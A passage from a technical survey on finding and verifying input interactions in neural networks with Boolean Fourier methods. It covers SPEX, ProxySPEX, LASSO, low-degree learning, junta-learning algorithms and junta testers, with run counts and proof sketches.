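If two sets include the same inputs out of 3 and 4, they collide, meaning that their coefficients are added together. The 5 is the sum of the coefficients of {2,3} and {1,3}, which both include input 3 but not input 4. Each coefficient of this small function is a bin that may hold no interactions, one or several.

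We can find out which by repeating the four runs with input 1 off, and again with input 2 off. Switching an input off reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that input.

| Bin | Both on | Input 1 off | Input 2 off | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | {2}, coefficient 2 |
| 3 only | 5 | 3 | −3 | several |
| 4 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | {1,2,3,4}, coefficient 1 |

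If a bin holds only one coefficient, its value changes only in sign, not in size, and the sign changes show which inputs are in the coefficient's set. The sizes 5, 3 and 3 differ, so that bin must hold more than one coefficient.

We can group the sets differently by leaving inputs 3 and 4 on and varying inputs 1 and 2. The bin for "1 only" is 1 with inputs 3 and 4 on, −1 with input 3 off and 1 with input 4 off, so it holds {1,3} with coefficient 1. This interaction contributes 1, −1 and 1 to the unsolved bin. Subtracting these from 5, 3 and −3 leaves 4, 4 and −4, which is a single coefficient of 4 on {2,3}, the last interaction to find.

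The example uses 15 of the 16 possible settings, so it saves almost nothing. The method saves more when there are more inputs, because the number of bins depends on the number of interactions rather than on 2ⁿ. In general, one picks b random groups of inputs and gives each group a switch that flips all its members. The 2^b settings of the switches give 2^b bins. Two sets of inputs share a bin if, for every group, both sets have an even number of members in that group or both have an odd number.

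Li and colleagues prove that, for at most about 2^(n/3) interactions, three such groupings, each with about 0.41 bins per interaction, are usually enough if one can tell which bins hold a single coefficient. The average bin then holds about 2.5 interactions, but enough bins hold just one to start the subtraction, and each subtraction can leave another bin with just one.

With noise, the sizes in a bin never match exactly, so Li and colleagues repeat each membership test from many random starting points and take a majority vote, or use an error-correcting code to reduce the number of runs. The code-based version needs about s · n runs and s · n² computing steps for s interactions. Their proof assumes that the interactions are drawn at random from all 2ⁿ sets. With a thousand inputs, nearly all such sets would have order close to 500, very unlike the interactions people hope to find in a network.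 Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem they tried.

### How SPEX uses low order

SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, uses the same bins and subtraction but far fewer tests per bin. Flipping inputs one at a time takes n tests, which is enough to identify any of the 2ⁿ sets. But 973 inputs have only about 7 × 10¹² sets of at most 5 inputs. In principle, 43 yes/no answers are enough to distinguish these, and SPEX uses 50 tests per bin.

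Each test flips a group of inputs and shows whether the unknown set has an odd number of members in that group. The groups come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. Normally, a sender transmits n message bits followed by check bits, each of which is the parity of a group of message bits. The receiver can correct up to t wrong bits in total.

In SPEX, the "message" has a 1 for each member of the unknown set and a 0 for every other input. The tests supply the check bits, but the message itself is unknown, so the decoder starts with n zeros in its place, which are wrong only at the members of the set. If the set is small, the decoder can correct these errors, and the corrected positions are the interaction.

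Decoding is guaranteed to work if the order of the set plus the number of wrong test results is at most t. Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so they are guaranteed to identify a pair despite three wrong results, but a set of five only if every result is right. With three groupings of 256 bins, and 50 tests plus one unflipped copy per bin, 973 inputs take 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs. Testing the inputs one at a time would take 748,032.

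For s interactions of order at most d, the number of runs grows roughly as s · d · log n, and the computing time as s · d · n times a logarithm. (The often-quoted s · d · n therefore doesn't count model runs.)

Wrong test results come mainly from small coefficients that share a bin with a large one. When a result is close to zero, its sign is unreliable, so the decoder also tries likely alternatives. It then checks that the decoded set belongs in the bin it came from, a check that a wrong set would pass by chance about once in 256 times. Finally, it checks that the set's predicted signs closely match the measured values. Kang and colleagues leave proving that the whole procedure works for future research.

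### Fitting a model to random masks

One can also run the network on random masks and find the coefficients by regression. List every set of order up to d, compute x^S for each set and mask, and choose the coefficients that minimise

the total squared error + λ · (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values).

The LASSO is a regression with a penalty that makes most coefficients exactly zero, so it can fit coefficients for far more sets than there are masks. Recovering a sparse list from so few measurements is called compressed sensing.

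The method needs the function to have few interactions, the assumed limit on their order to be correct, and the masks to keep different products from being strongly correlated. Uniformly random masks meet the last condition fairly well, since the correlation between two different products over m masks is around 1/√m. As a rule of thumb, the number of masks should grow as s, the number of interactions, times the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. For 100 interactions among the 166,667,501 sets of order up to three on a thousand inputs, that means about 1,900 masks, times an unknown constant. Butler and colleagues use similar reasoning to choose their number of masks, but say that the theoretical bounds don't directly apply.

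The main difficulty is computation, because a table of 1,900 masks by 166,667,501 sets has about 3 × 10¹¹ entries. Stopping at pairs is much easier, since it leaves only 500,501 candidate sets. Kang and colleagues suggest using the LASSO directly when the number of inputs and the order are small enough. They also find that regression on Fourier products usually gives a higher R² than regression on ANDs.

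ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, finds interactions without listing the candidates. It fits gradient boosted trees to the network's outputs on masked inputs. Gradient boosting adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then reads the interactions from the trees without running the network again.

Reading a tree works upwards from the leaves. A leaf is a constant. If a node tests input i, and its branches compute a when the input is on and b when it is off, then the node computes

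(a + b)/2 + xᵢ(a − b)/2.

Suppose a tree outputs 4 if inputs 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise. The branch where input 1 is on computes 2 + 2x₂, and the other computes 0. Combining them gives 1 + x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₂. A tree of depth d has at most 4^d nonzero coefficients, and the coefficients of different trees add. Butler and colleagues keep the largest few hundred coefficients and, if that does better in cross-validation, refit them to the original outputs by regression.

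Trees are good at finding staircases because the first split is on an input that matters alone, and later splits are on inputs that matter once that one is fixed. In Butler and colleagues' tests, using trees gave explanations as faithful as those from SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

### Comparing the methods

Here n is the number of inputs, s the number of interactions and d their highest order. The entries leave out constants and some logarithms.

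| Method | Model runs | Computing time | Noise tolerance | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich–Levin, shared runs | n/θ⁴ | n²/θ⁶ | random noise averages out | the coefficients that matter are at least θ |
| Sparse transform (SPRIGHT) | s · n | s · n² | good, at a fixed noise level | few interactions, on random sets |
| SPEX | s · d · log n | s · d · n | up to t minus the order wrong tests per bin | few interactions, of order at most t |
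| LASSO | s · d · log n (rule of thumb) | at least n^d | good with enough masks | few interactions, of order at most d |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n in tests | mostly fitting trees | good with enough masks | high orders build on lower ones |

For a large network, the choice between SPEX and Goldreich–Levin usually depends on how many runs each needs. When Butler and colleagues masked attention heads, each run meant answering 120 questions and took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, SPEX's 39,168 runs would take 18 hours and Goldreich–Levin's 320 million would take 17 years. Goldreich–Levin suits small networks, or functions with a few very large coefficients, and its proof makes no assumption about the order of the interactions.

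### How the searches fail

All these methods fail on a function with many small coefficients. On the majority of 101 votes, Goldreich–Levin with θ = 0.05 finds the single votes but none of the larger sets, so its R² is only 0.64. The failure is visible during the search, because heavy buckets keep splitting until every part is too light to keep. In SPEX and the sparse transform, bins with a lot of weight never reduce to one coefficient. The LASSO may still return a list, but a new draw of masks will give a different one. In every case, the squares of the listed coefficients sum to well under the function's total weight, which we can measure by averaging f(x)² over random settings.

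If a model's answers vary slightly between runs on the same mask, the errors average out in Goldreich–Levin because each product uses two separate runs. Errors that are always the same for a given mask don't average out, but they change a coefficient by at most their average absolute size, so large coefficients stay large. *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022) uses this to search with noisy queries.

With too few runs, random error can make empty buckets look heavy. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) describes this problem in a search for the largest coefficients of codes that neural networks had learned. A smaller θ needs more runs, so one has to choose the two together. The researchers adjusted θ by binary search and estimated each result's weight again. They took a new weight below θ²/2 as a sign that θ was too small. They also repeated the search ten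 times at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 800 queries, to see when the estimates settled.

If the order limit is too low, R² stops improving however many masks are used. A LASSO limited to pairs can't get an R² above 3/4 on the majority of three. Raising the limit to three brings R² to 1, so raising the limit once is worthwhile even when a list looks good. In SPEX, a set of order above t usually leaves its bin unsolved, though the decoder can also return a wrong set of lower order.

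ProxySPEX has trouble with isolated interactions, where no single input improves the fit on its own, so the trees have no basis for choosing their first split. Butler and colleagues tested it on a sum of ten interactions, each on five random inputs, with no lower-order terms, and the trees did poorly. A low R² for the trees themselves on masks they weren't fitted to is a sign of this problem.

Rarely active features are a further problem because SPEX and the sparse transform depend on fair-coin settings. Goldreich–Levin still works in principle if φ^A replaces y^A, but at p = 0.01 the product φ^A for three features can reach 985, which makes the estimates very noisy. Alternatively, as in the section on rare features, we can free about 20 of a thousand features at a time and switch off the rest. Twenty features have only about a million settings, so any of these methods can handle one round.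 However, a given pair is free together in only one round in 2,500, and a given triple in one in 125,000.

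## Finding the interactions from observed examples only

Sometimes a team can't choose the inputs. It may have only a log of a model's past inputs and outputs, or may care about combinations of features that it can't produce on demand. Most of the searches in the previous section then stop working, because they compare settings that differ in chosen ways, and random examples almost never form such pairs. Among a million settings of a thousand inputs, with each input set by a fair coin flip, even the two most similar settings differ on about 390 inputs, so the team can't use the log to compare settings that differ in only one input.

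We can still estimate any single coefficient from random examples, by averaging f(x) · x^S. The difficulty is knowing which sets to try.

### Estimating every coefficient up to a given order

The low-degree algorithm, by Linial, Mansour and Nisan, estimates the coefficient of every set of order up to d from the same N examples and uses the estimates as the list. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, each estimate has an average squared error of at most 1/N. By Parseval these errors add up, so the error of the whole list is at most the number of sets divided by N, plus any weight above order d. A thousand inputs have 166,667,501 sets of order up to 3, so bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 1.7 billion examples. For n inputs, both the number of sets and the number of examples grow as n^d.

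Nearly all of this error comes from sets whose true coefficients are zero or tiny. Dropping the small estimates removes most of it, provided the dropped coefficients have little total weight. In *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) proved that with this method, for functions of degree d with outputs from −1 to 1, the number of random examples (the title's "random queries") needs to grow only as log n. The lecture notes *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) describe the method as almost the same as the low-degree algorithm, with one new inequality.

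The case d = 1 shows why it works. By the Chebyshev argument in the section on junta theorems, the absolute values of the order-1 coefficients add up to at most d, which is 1 here. So at most 1/θ of these absolute values are θ or larger, and the coefficients below θ have total weight at most θ.

For higher degrees, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality replaces this argument. It dates from 1931 and came from a question about the convergence of infinite series. In its version for on/off inputs,

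Σ |f̂(S)|^(2d/(d+1)) ≤ B^(2d/(d+1)),

where B depends on d but not on n. Parseval gives a similar bound with exponent 2, which would allow the weight to be spread over any number of tiny coefficients. The exponent here is smaller (3/2 for d = 3), and this rules that out. Coefficients below θ have a total weight of at most θ^(2/(d+1)) · B^(2d/(d+1)), which equals ε if θ = ε^((d+1)/2)/B^d. Estimating M coefficients to within about θ takes on the order of (log M)/θ² examples, because the chance of a large error in any one estimate falls exponentially with the number of examples. The total is therefore about

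(B^(2d)/ε^(d+1)) · d log n,

times a factor that depends only on d.

Here are the numbers for d = 3 and an error of 0.1. The last column uses Eskenazis and Ivanisvili's explicit constants with 95% confidence and sets B to 1, its smallest possible value.

| Inputs | Sets of order up to 3 | Examples, keeping every estimate | Examples, dropping small estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
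| 1,000,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁸ |

If the function is also sparse, far fewer examples are enough. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) gives a bound that depends on the number of interactions instead of B. For 100 interactions of order up to 3, the bound is about 410,000 examples with a thousand inputs and 780,000 with a million. A yes/no decision of degree 3 needs even fewer, about 2,900 with a thousand inputs. Its coefficients are all multiples of 1/4, so estimating each one to within 1/8 and rounding recovers the decision exactly.

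The running time doesn't improve in the same way, because the algorithm still computes an estimate for every set before dropping the small estimates. With a million inputs, about 5,500 examples are enough to recover a decision of degree 3, but the algorithm has to average over them for each of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets.

The number of examples needed must grow at least in proportion to log n. With log₂ n or fewer random examples, two given inputs have at least a 1/n chance of agreeing in every example, in which case the learner can't tell which one the output copies. Eskenazis and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^d log n that holds even when the learner chooses the examples. They also show that learning a bounded function of degree d exactly can take as many queries as there are sets of at most d inputs, so the saving depends on accepting some error.

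The 2021 result used a bound on B that grows as e^(c√(d log d)) for a constant c. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, September 2026) later improved this to a constant times d²⁷. The proof splits the inputs into two random groups, so that most interactions of order 12 or more have at least a sixth of their members in each group. It then uses hypercontractivity to bound the coefficients of these interactions, using functions in which one group is fixed. If M is the largest possible value of a suitably weighted sum of coefficients, orders 12 and above contribute at most 3M/4 and the first eleven orders at most Cd²² for a constant C, so M is at most 4Cd²². Removing the weights raises the power of d from 22 to 27.

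Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026), in *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*, lowered the power to about 2.943 by sharpening the estimates for the first three orders. The factor B^(2d) in the number of examples now grows as d^O(d), close to the lower bound's 2^d. This matters mainly for high degrees, since with the unspecified constants set to 1, the new bound on B is smaller than the old one only from degree 30 upwards.

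### Finding a junta

A faster algorithm would have to avoid trying every set. The standard test case is a problem Blum and Langley posed in 1994, which is to find an unknown k-junta from random examples labelled by it. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) describes it as one of the most studied problems in learning theory. Nobody has found an algorithm for fair-coin inputs whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

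Brute force checks every set of k inputs. If two examples have the same values on the set but different outputs, the set must be missing a relevant input. About 2^k log n examples are enough, according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, 2026). For n = 1,000 and k = 5, that is a few hundred examples, but there are 8.25 × 10¹² sets of five to check. The running time grows as n^k.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio made the first real improvement by combining two methods. The first estimates all coefficients of orders 1 to t, for some t, which takes about n^t steps. If a coefficient isn't zero, every input in its set is relevant, and the algorithm can fix those inputs and continue with a smaller problem. The second method covers juntas that have no interactions of orders 1 to t. It writes the decision with 0s and 1s, as a sum of products in which 1 + 1 = 0, and for these juntas no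 product has more than k − t inputs.

This follows from counting the settings of the k relevant inputs that give "yes". The product of the inputs in a set S appears in the sum exactly when an odd number of settings give "yes" with every input outside S off. Since the junta has no interactions of orders 1 to t, fixing any t inputs doesn't change the share of settings that give "yes", so every way of fixing t inputs leaves the same number of "yes" settings. Each input left unfixed doubles that number, so fixing fewer than t inputs always leaves an even number. If S has more than k − t members, fewer than t inputs lie outside it, so its product can't appear.

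Each example then gives one linear equation in about n^(k−t) unknowns. Solving such a system takes about as long as multiplying matrices of the same size. Multiplying two m-by-m matrices takes about m^ω steps, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, so the second method takes about n^(ω(k−t)) steps. Setting t = ω(k − t) makes the two methods take equally long, which gives n^(ωk/(ω+1)) steps, or about n^(0.7k).

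In 2012 Gregory Valiant sped up the first method. Suppose the output correlates with x₁x₂x₃x₄. Then x₁x₂ correlates with the output times x₃x₄. One can therefore list all products of two inputs, list them again multiplied by the output, and look for a pair of entries, one from each list, that correlate across the examples. Comparing every pair would save nothing. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015), in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations*, explain how to avoid this:

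- Multiply together the values from several randomly chosen examples, which raises each correlation to a power. With four examples at a time, correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.06 and 0.0001.
- Add up random groups of entries with random signs, and compare whole groups by fast matrix multiplication.
- Check individual pairs only within the groups that stand out.

Their version takes about N^(2ω/3) steps for lists of N entries. To find an interaction of order j, each list needs about n^(j/2) entries, so the search takes n^(ωj/3) steps, as many as Valiant's algorithm takes. Setting this equal to the n^(ω(k−j)) steps for the linear equations gives j = 3k/4 and a total of n^(ωk/4). With the bounds on ω known at the time, that was just under n^(0.6k).

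Both results improve automatically when ω falls. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4, down from 2.3712. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, the formulas give:

| Method | Exponent of n at ω = 2.3712 | Exponent at ω = 9/4 | Steps before | Steps now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | k | k | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio | 0.703k | 0.692k | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
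| Valiant | 0.593k | 0.5625k | 7.8 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |

These figures leave out constants, which are huge for the fast correlation search. A coefficient of a five-input decision can be as small as 1/16. If we allow 0.1 of slack in ω, Karppa and colleagues' bound includes a factor of about 10²⁵. The method of Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio is more practical, but t has to be a whole number. For k = 5 the best choice is t = 4, which means estimating the coefficients of about 41 billion sets. The only nonconstant juntas this step can miss are the parity of all five inputs and its reverse, and solving for a parity involves only a thousand unknowns. At this size, the new value of ω makes no practical difference.

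The problem is easy when we can choose the input values. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a binary search that starts from two settings of the inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halves the set of inputs on which they differ. Finding one relevant input among a thousand takes about ten runs of the network, so finding five takes about 50. Tabulating the function on those five takes another 32 runs, and finding the starting pairs takes from a handful to a few hundred.

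### Parity with noise

Parity is the extreme case for any search that starts with low orders, because it has no lower-order interactions. But it is easy to learn from random examples when there is no noise. Each example gives a linear equation with one unknown per input. With 1,000 inputs, slightly more than 1,000 examples usually determine which of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parities is correct.

A small amount of noise ruins this method. Solving the system requires adding about 500 equations for each unknown. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, each sum is right only slightly more often than a coin flip, and its correlation with the correct value is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A network's output is rarely a single parity, and the other interactions act much like noise.

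According to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm for parities of any order is Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's, which takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. With the constant set to 1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a thousand inputs. If the order is at most k, the correlation search takes about n^(ωk/3) steps, which is now n^(0.75k). For a thousand inputs and k = 5, that is 1.8 × 10¹¹ steps, ignoring constant factors.

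There is also a proof that a broad class of methods must fail. In Kearns's statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and output and receives its average to within τ, but never receives individual examples. Servedio notes that most known learning algorithms have a version that works this way. Solving linear equations is an exception.

The proof uses Parseval's identity. Each question measures the correlation between the output and some function b(x) with values between −1 and 1, plus a term that doesn't depend on the output. If the output is the parity of S, the correlation is b̂(S). The squares of b's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ. For every other set, "zero" is an acceptable answer for the correlation, so each question rules out at most 1/τ² sets. With τ = 0.01, roughly the precision that 10,000 examples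 provide, a question rules out at most 10,000 of the 8.25 × 10¹² sets of five. Finding the right set can then take more than 800 million questions.

A search that works up from single effects therefore cannot find an interaction that has no lower-order effects. For the parity of five inputs, every estimate at orders 1 to 4 is sampling error, and more data only brings those estimates closer to zero. The staircases that networks learn easily do have lower-order effects, so this kind of search can find their interactions. With fair-coin examples, finding an isolated interaction requires a search at its own order or one of the faster correlation methods.

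### Other distributions

These difficulties depend heavily on each input being on exactly half the time. If each input is on 60% of the time, its mean is 0.2, and the covariance between one of five inputs and their parity is 0.2⁴ × (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.0015, instead of zero. Detecting this takes about ten million examples, but only a thousand estimates.

With rare features the effect is much larger. If each feature is on 1% of the time, single features explain 92% of the variance of the parity of five. The AND of two such features is mostly a pair interaction, but it still has a correlation of 0.1 with each feature, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. In a full network, though, this correlation is mixed with any effect the feature has on its own.

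Kalai and Teng made this precise for independent inputs. If each input's probability of being on is shifted slightly at random, every relevant input almost certainly correlates with the output, and the learner can find a k-junta in time polynomial in n and 2^k. But when inputs are correlated with each other, an irrelevant input can correlate with the output through a relevant one. For example, a feature for accented letters might appear to matter only because it is often on when a feature for French is on.

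Chandrasekaran and Klivans solve this for Markov random fields, which are distributions described by a graph where each input is independent of the rest given the values of its neighbours. Their algorithm fixes the values of an input's neighbours and measures the correlation between that input and the output among the examples with those values. This correlation is zero if the input is irrelevant. If the input is relevant, a small random shift in how often each input tends to be on almost certainly makes the correlation nonzero for some values of the neighbours. The running time is polynomial in n as long as k and the number of neighbours grow no faster than log n and the dependencies have bounded strength.

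However, the guaranteed correlation is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for k = 5, shifts of up to 0.1 and independent inputs. Confirming a correlation that small would take more than 10³⁰ examples. The true correlation can be far larger, as in the 60% example.

Logs can also help if successive records differ in only a few inputs. Chandrasekaran and Klivans cite several polynomial-time algorithms for examples from a random walk, in which each setting is a small change from the last. A learner can use such logs to make some of the comparisons that would otherwise require queries.

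### When a guarantee must cover the real data

Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove a limit on combining a log with queries to the network. The queries would provide speed, and the log would be used to make sure that the result holds for real inputs. In their setting, a learner can either return a rule or reject the data. It must return a rule if the data have the assumed distribution, such as fair coins. Any rule it returns must be nearly as accurate on the actual data as the best rule of the chosen kind, for example the best k-junta.

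Queries can't make such a learner dramatically faster than the best one that uses random examples alone. The proof uses the learner to test whether a set of labels is pure noise or follows a simple rule. We answer each of the learner's queries with a coin flip. We also flip a coin for each random example, and keep the example only if its label matches the flip. If the labels are noise, the kept labels look like fair coin flips, so the learner has to return a rule, and that rule will be wrong about half the time. If the labels follow a simple rule, the learner must either return an accurate rule or reject the data. Its response therefore separates the two cases, even though the answers to its queries contained no information about the labels. Such a test can be used to learn from random examples.

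If learning sparse parities with noise is as hard as most researchers believe, no learner of this kind can find the best k-junta in fewer than about n^Ω(k) steps, even with queries. Lange and Qiao also show, without that assumption, that the limit applies to learners that use queries only to estimate averages, including influences. When a team draws random masks itself, it knows their distribution and doesn't need to test it, so the fast searches keep their guarantees for masked inputs. The limit applies when the same list needs a guarantee for logged data whose distribution is unknown.

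## Checking that the list is complete

Checking a list takes much less computation than finding it. Finding a parity of five inputs among a thousand from random examples can take more than 10¹¹ steps. Twenty fresh examples are enough to check a proposed set of five, because a wrong set would match all twenty with probability about one in a million.

### Measuring the residual

Let the residual r(x) be the network's output f(x) minus the list's prediction. By Parseval's identity, the average of r(x)² is the sum of the squared gaps between the listed and true coefficients, plus the weight of the sets not on the list. We can estimate this average by running the network on new random masks. They have to be new because a list usually fits the masks used to build it better than it fits others. The number of masks needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the order of the missing interactions.

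Suppose the outputs and predictions all lie between 0 and 1, so each squared error does too. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N such errors differs from the true mean by η or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nη²). For 95% confidence, this requires N = 1.84/η². With 10,000 masks, as Kang and colleagues used, η is 0.014. If the outputs have a variance of 0.1 and the measured error is 0.005, the measured R² is 0.95. At that confidence, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that the true R² is at least 0.81.

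The spread of the measured errors usually gives a narrower interval. If the residual is roughly normal, the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.007, and their average has a standard error of 0.00007. The 95% interval for R² is then 0.949 to 0.951, treating the variance as known. This interval can be badly wrong if most of the error comes from a few rare masks that the sample missed. Hoeffding's inequality holds even in that case, which is why its interval is so wide.

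A team that tries 1,000 lists on the same masks and keeps the best needs nearly three times as many masks for the same guarantee. If the network's output varies randomly between runs on the same mask, that variation adds to the squared error. Running the network twice on each mask and multiplying the two residuals, instead of squaring one, removes the added error on average.

We can use the same runs to check whether the remaining error comes from inaccurate coefficients or missing interactions. For a listed set S, the average of r(x) · x^S estimates the error in its coefficient. The sum of the squares of these estimates approximates how much of the average squared residual comes from listed coefficients. With 300 terms and 10,000 masks, sampling noise inflates this sum by about 3% of the average squared residual. If listed coefficients account for most of the error, refitting them will help.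 Otherwise the search has missed interactions.

We can roughly estimate the order of the missing interactions by adding noise to the inputs. If we turn x into y by flipping each input independently with probability 5%, the average of r(x)r(y) is the sum of the residual's weights at every order k, each multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. This average is 81% of the average squared residual if only pairs are missing, and about 12% if only interactions of order 20 are missing.

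### Testing whether only a few inputs matter

When the residual is large, it helps to know whether the function depends on only a few inputs. A junta tester must accept every k-junta with probability at least 2/3. It must also reject, with at least that probability, every function that is ε-far from all k-juntas, meaning the function disagrees with each of them on at least a fraction ε of settings. The tester may accept or reject any other function.

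The standard method comes from Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*:

1. Divide the inputs at random into s blocks. All the blocks start out open.
2. Draw a random setting x. Make a second setting y by redrawing the inputs in the open blocks and keeping the others as they are in x. Run the function on both.
3. If the outputs differ, use binary search to find a block that contains a relevant input, and close that block.
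4. Reject once more than k blocks are closed. Otherwise, accept after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds of steps 2 and 3.

The binary search works as in the previous section, but on whole blocks. Suppose x gives "yes", y gives "no", and they differ in blocks 2, 5, 7 and 9. We start from x and change blocks 2 and 5 to their values in y. If the output is still "yes", we also change block 7. If the output is now "no", block 7 must contain a relevant input, because nothing else changed between the last two runs.

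The tester never rejects a k-junta. The blocks don't overlap, so finding k + 1 blocks that each contain a relevant input proves that the function depends on at least k + 1 inputs.

To see why the tester rejects functions that are ε-far from every k-junta, suppose first that each input has its own block, and let J be the set of at most k inputs found so far. If we fix the redrawn values of all the other inputs, f(y) depends only on the inputs in J. It is therefore a k-junta, so it disagrees with f(x) with probability at least ε. Larger blocks complicate this, because closing a block also removes its other inputs from the test. Blais proves that with s = 10²⁰k⁹/ε⁵ blocks, the probability of disagreement usually stays at least ε/2. Finding k + 1 blocks then takes at most 2(k + 1)/ε rounds on average, and the tester allows six times as many.

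For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the test takes at most 13,200 rounds of two runs each. The formula gives 10³⁹ blocks, so each binary search takes up to 130 runs, and there are at most 11 searches. The total is below 28,000 runs, however many inputs the function has. Beame (2014) suggests in *Property Testing of Functions, Junta Testing* that the huge constant in s is probably an artefact of the proof. No network has 10³⁹ inputs, so each input can have its own block. With a thousand inputs, a search then takes 10 runs, and a direct calculation shows that 1,700 rounds are enough to reject an ε-far function with 95% probability. That is about 3,500 runs, including the searches.

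In general, testing whether a function is a k-junta takes O(k log k + k/ε) evaluations. Beame gives a short proof that the number must grow at least in proportion to k. Two people each hold a set of k + 1 inputs, and they want to know whether the sets share one member or none. The product of their two parities is the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one set. There are 2k such inputs if the sets share a member and 2k + 2 if they don't, and a parity of 2k + 2 inputs disagrees with every 2k-junta on half of the settings. A tester for 2k-juntas would therefore answer their question, and they could run it together by exchanging two bits per setting. Answering the question takes on the order of k bits of communication, so the tester must use at least on the order of k settings.

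Sağlam (2018), in *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences*, again used parities to raise the lower bound to Ω(k log k), which matches the number of runs Blais's tester needs when ε is fixed. For very small ε, the k/ε term in that number dominates. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, reduced the number of runs to O(k · 2^k + 1/ε). For k = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, with constants set to 1, this is about 1 million runs instead of 10 million. At ε = 0.01, Blais's tester still needs fewer runs.

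### Accepting functions that are close to a junta

Real networks will usually fail such a test. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) points out that the standard testers reject as soon as they find k + 1 relevant inputs, however little influence those inputs have. Suppose ten inputs nearly determine a decision, and redrawing the other 990 changes it only 0.1% of the time. Over 13,200 rounds, Blais's tester would encounter about 13 such changes, and once it has found the main ten inputs, a single change is enough to make it reject. The problem is worse for a raw score, because almost any change to the inputs alters the score slightly.

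A tolerant tester accepts functions within ε₁ of some k-junta and rejects those at least ε₂ from every k-junta. If the list already names the junta's inputs, the tester only has to redraw all the other inputs and count how often the decision changes. If it changes in 200 of 10,000 trials, the best junta on the named inputs is wrong on between 1% and 2% of input settings, apart from sampling error.

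To derive this range, let m be the average of the ±1 output for a given setting of the named inputs. The best junta outputs the sign of m, so its error is (1 − the average of |m|)/2. Redrawing the other inputs changes the output with probability (1 − the average of m²)/2. That probability is 2% here, so the average of m² is 0.96. The average of |m| lies between 0.96 and its square root, about 0.98, which gives the two limits. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) states the same bounds in terms of the Fourier weight on sets that aren't contained in the named inputs, which is 0.04 here.

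The hard problem is to decide whether some set of k inputs is enough when no set has been proposed. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) gives the best known tester, which takes 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) runs for a fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂. (The tilde hides powers of log k.) If the tester must choose all its settings in advance, the exponent must grow roughly as √k, and *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) gives a tester that achieves this. Because of the hidden factors, these formulas can't be used to estimate the number of runs at k = 10.

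Chen and Patel proved that tolerant testing needs at least k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))) queries when ε₁ and ε₂ lie between 0.01 and 0.49. To see the idea in a small case, take k + 2 inputs and hide two of them. For each setting of the other k, the hidden pair has four settings. In the first case, the four outputs are random except that the number of "yes" outputs is odd. They always split three to one, so a junta on the other k inputs can be right 75% of the time. In the second case, all the outputs are independent coin flips, and the best k-junta is right only about 69% of the time when k is large. But any three of the four outputs are independent coin flips in both cases. A tester therefore can't distinguish the cases until it has tried all four settings of the hidden pair with the other inputs held fixed, and it isn't told which pair is hidden. Hiding more inputs makes them harder to find but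 narrows the gap between the two cases.

A tester needs fewer runs if it doesn't have to determine the number of inputs precisely. Chen and Patel describe an earlier tester that accepts functions within ε/16 of a k-junta and rejects those ε-far from every 4k-junta, with a number of runs polynomial in k and 1/ε. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, it separates functions within 0.6% of a 10-junta from those at least 10% from every 40-junta. The tester in *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) allows any gap ε between the two distances, but compares k-juntas with juntas on O(k/ε²) inputs. For k = 10 and a gap of 0.1, O(k/ε²) is a thousand inputs even with the constant set to 1, so the test would be useless for a network with only a thousand inputs.

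### Testing for low degree or few interactions

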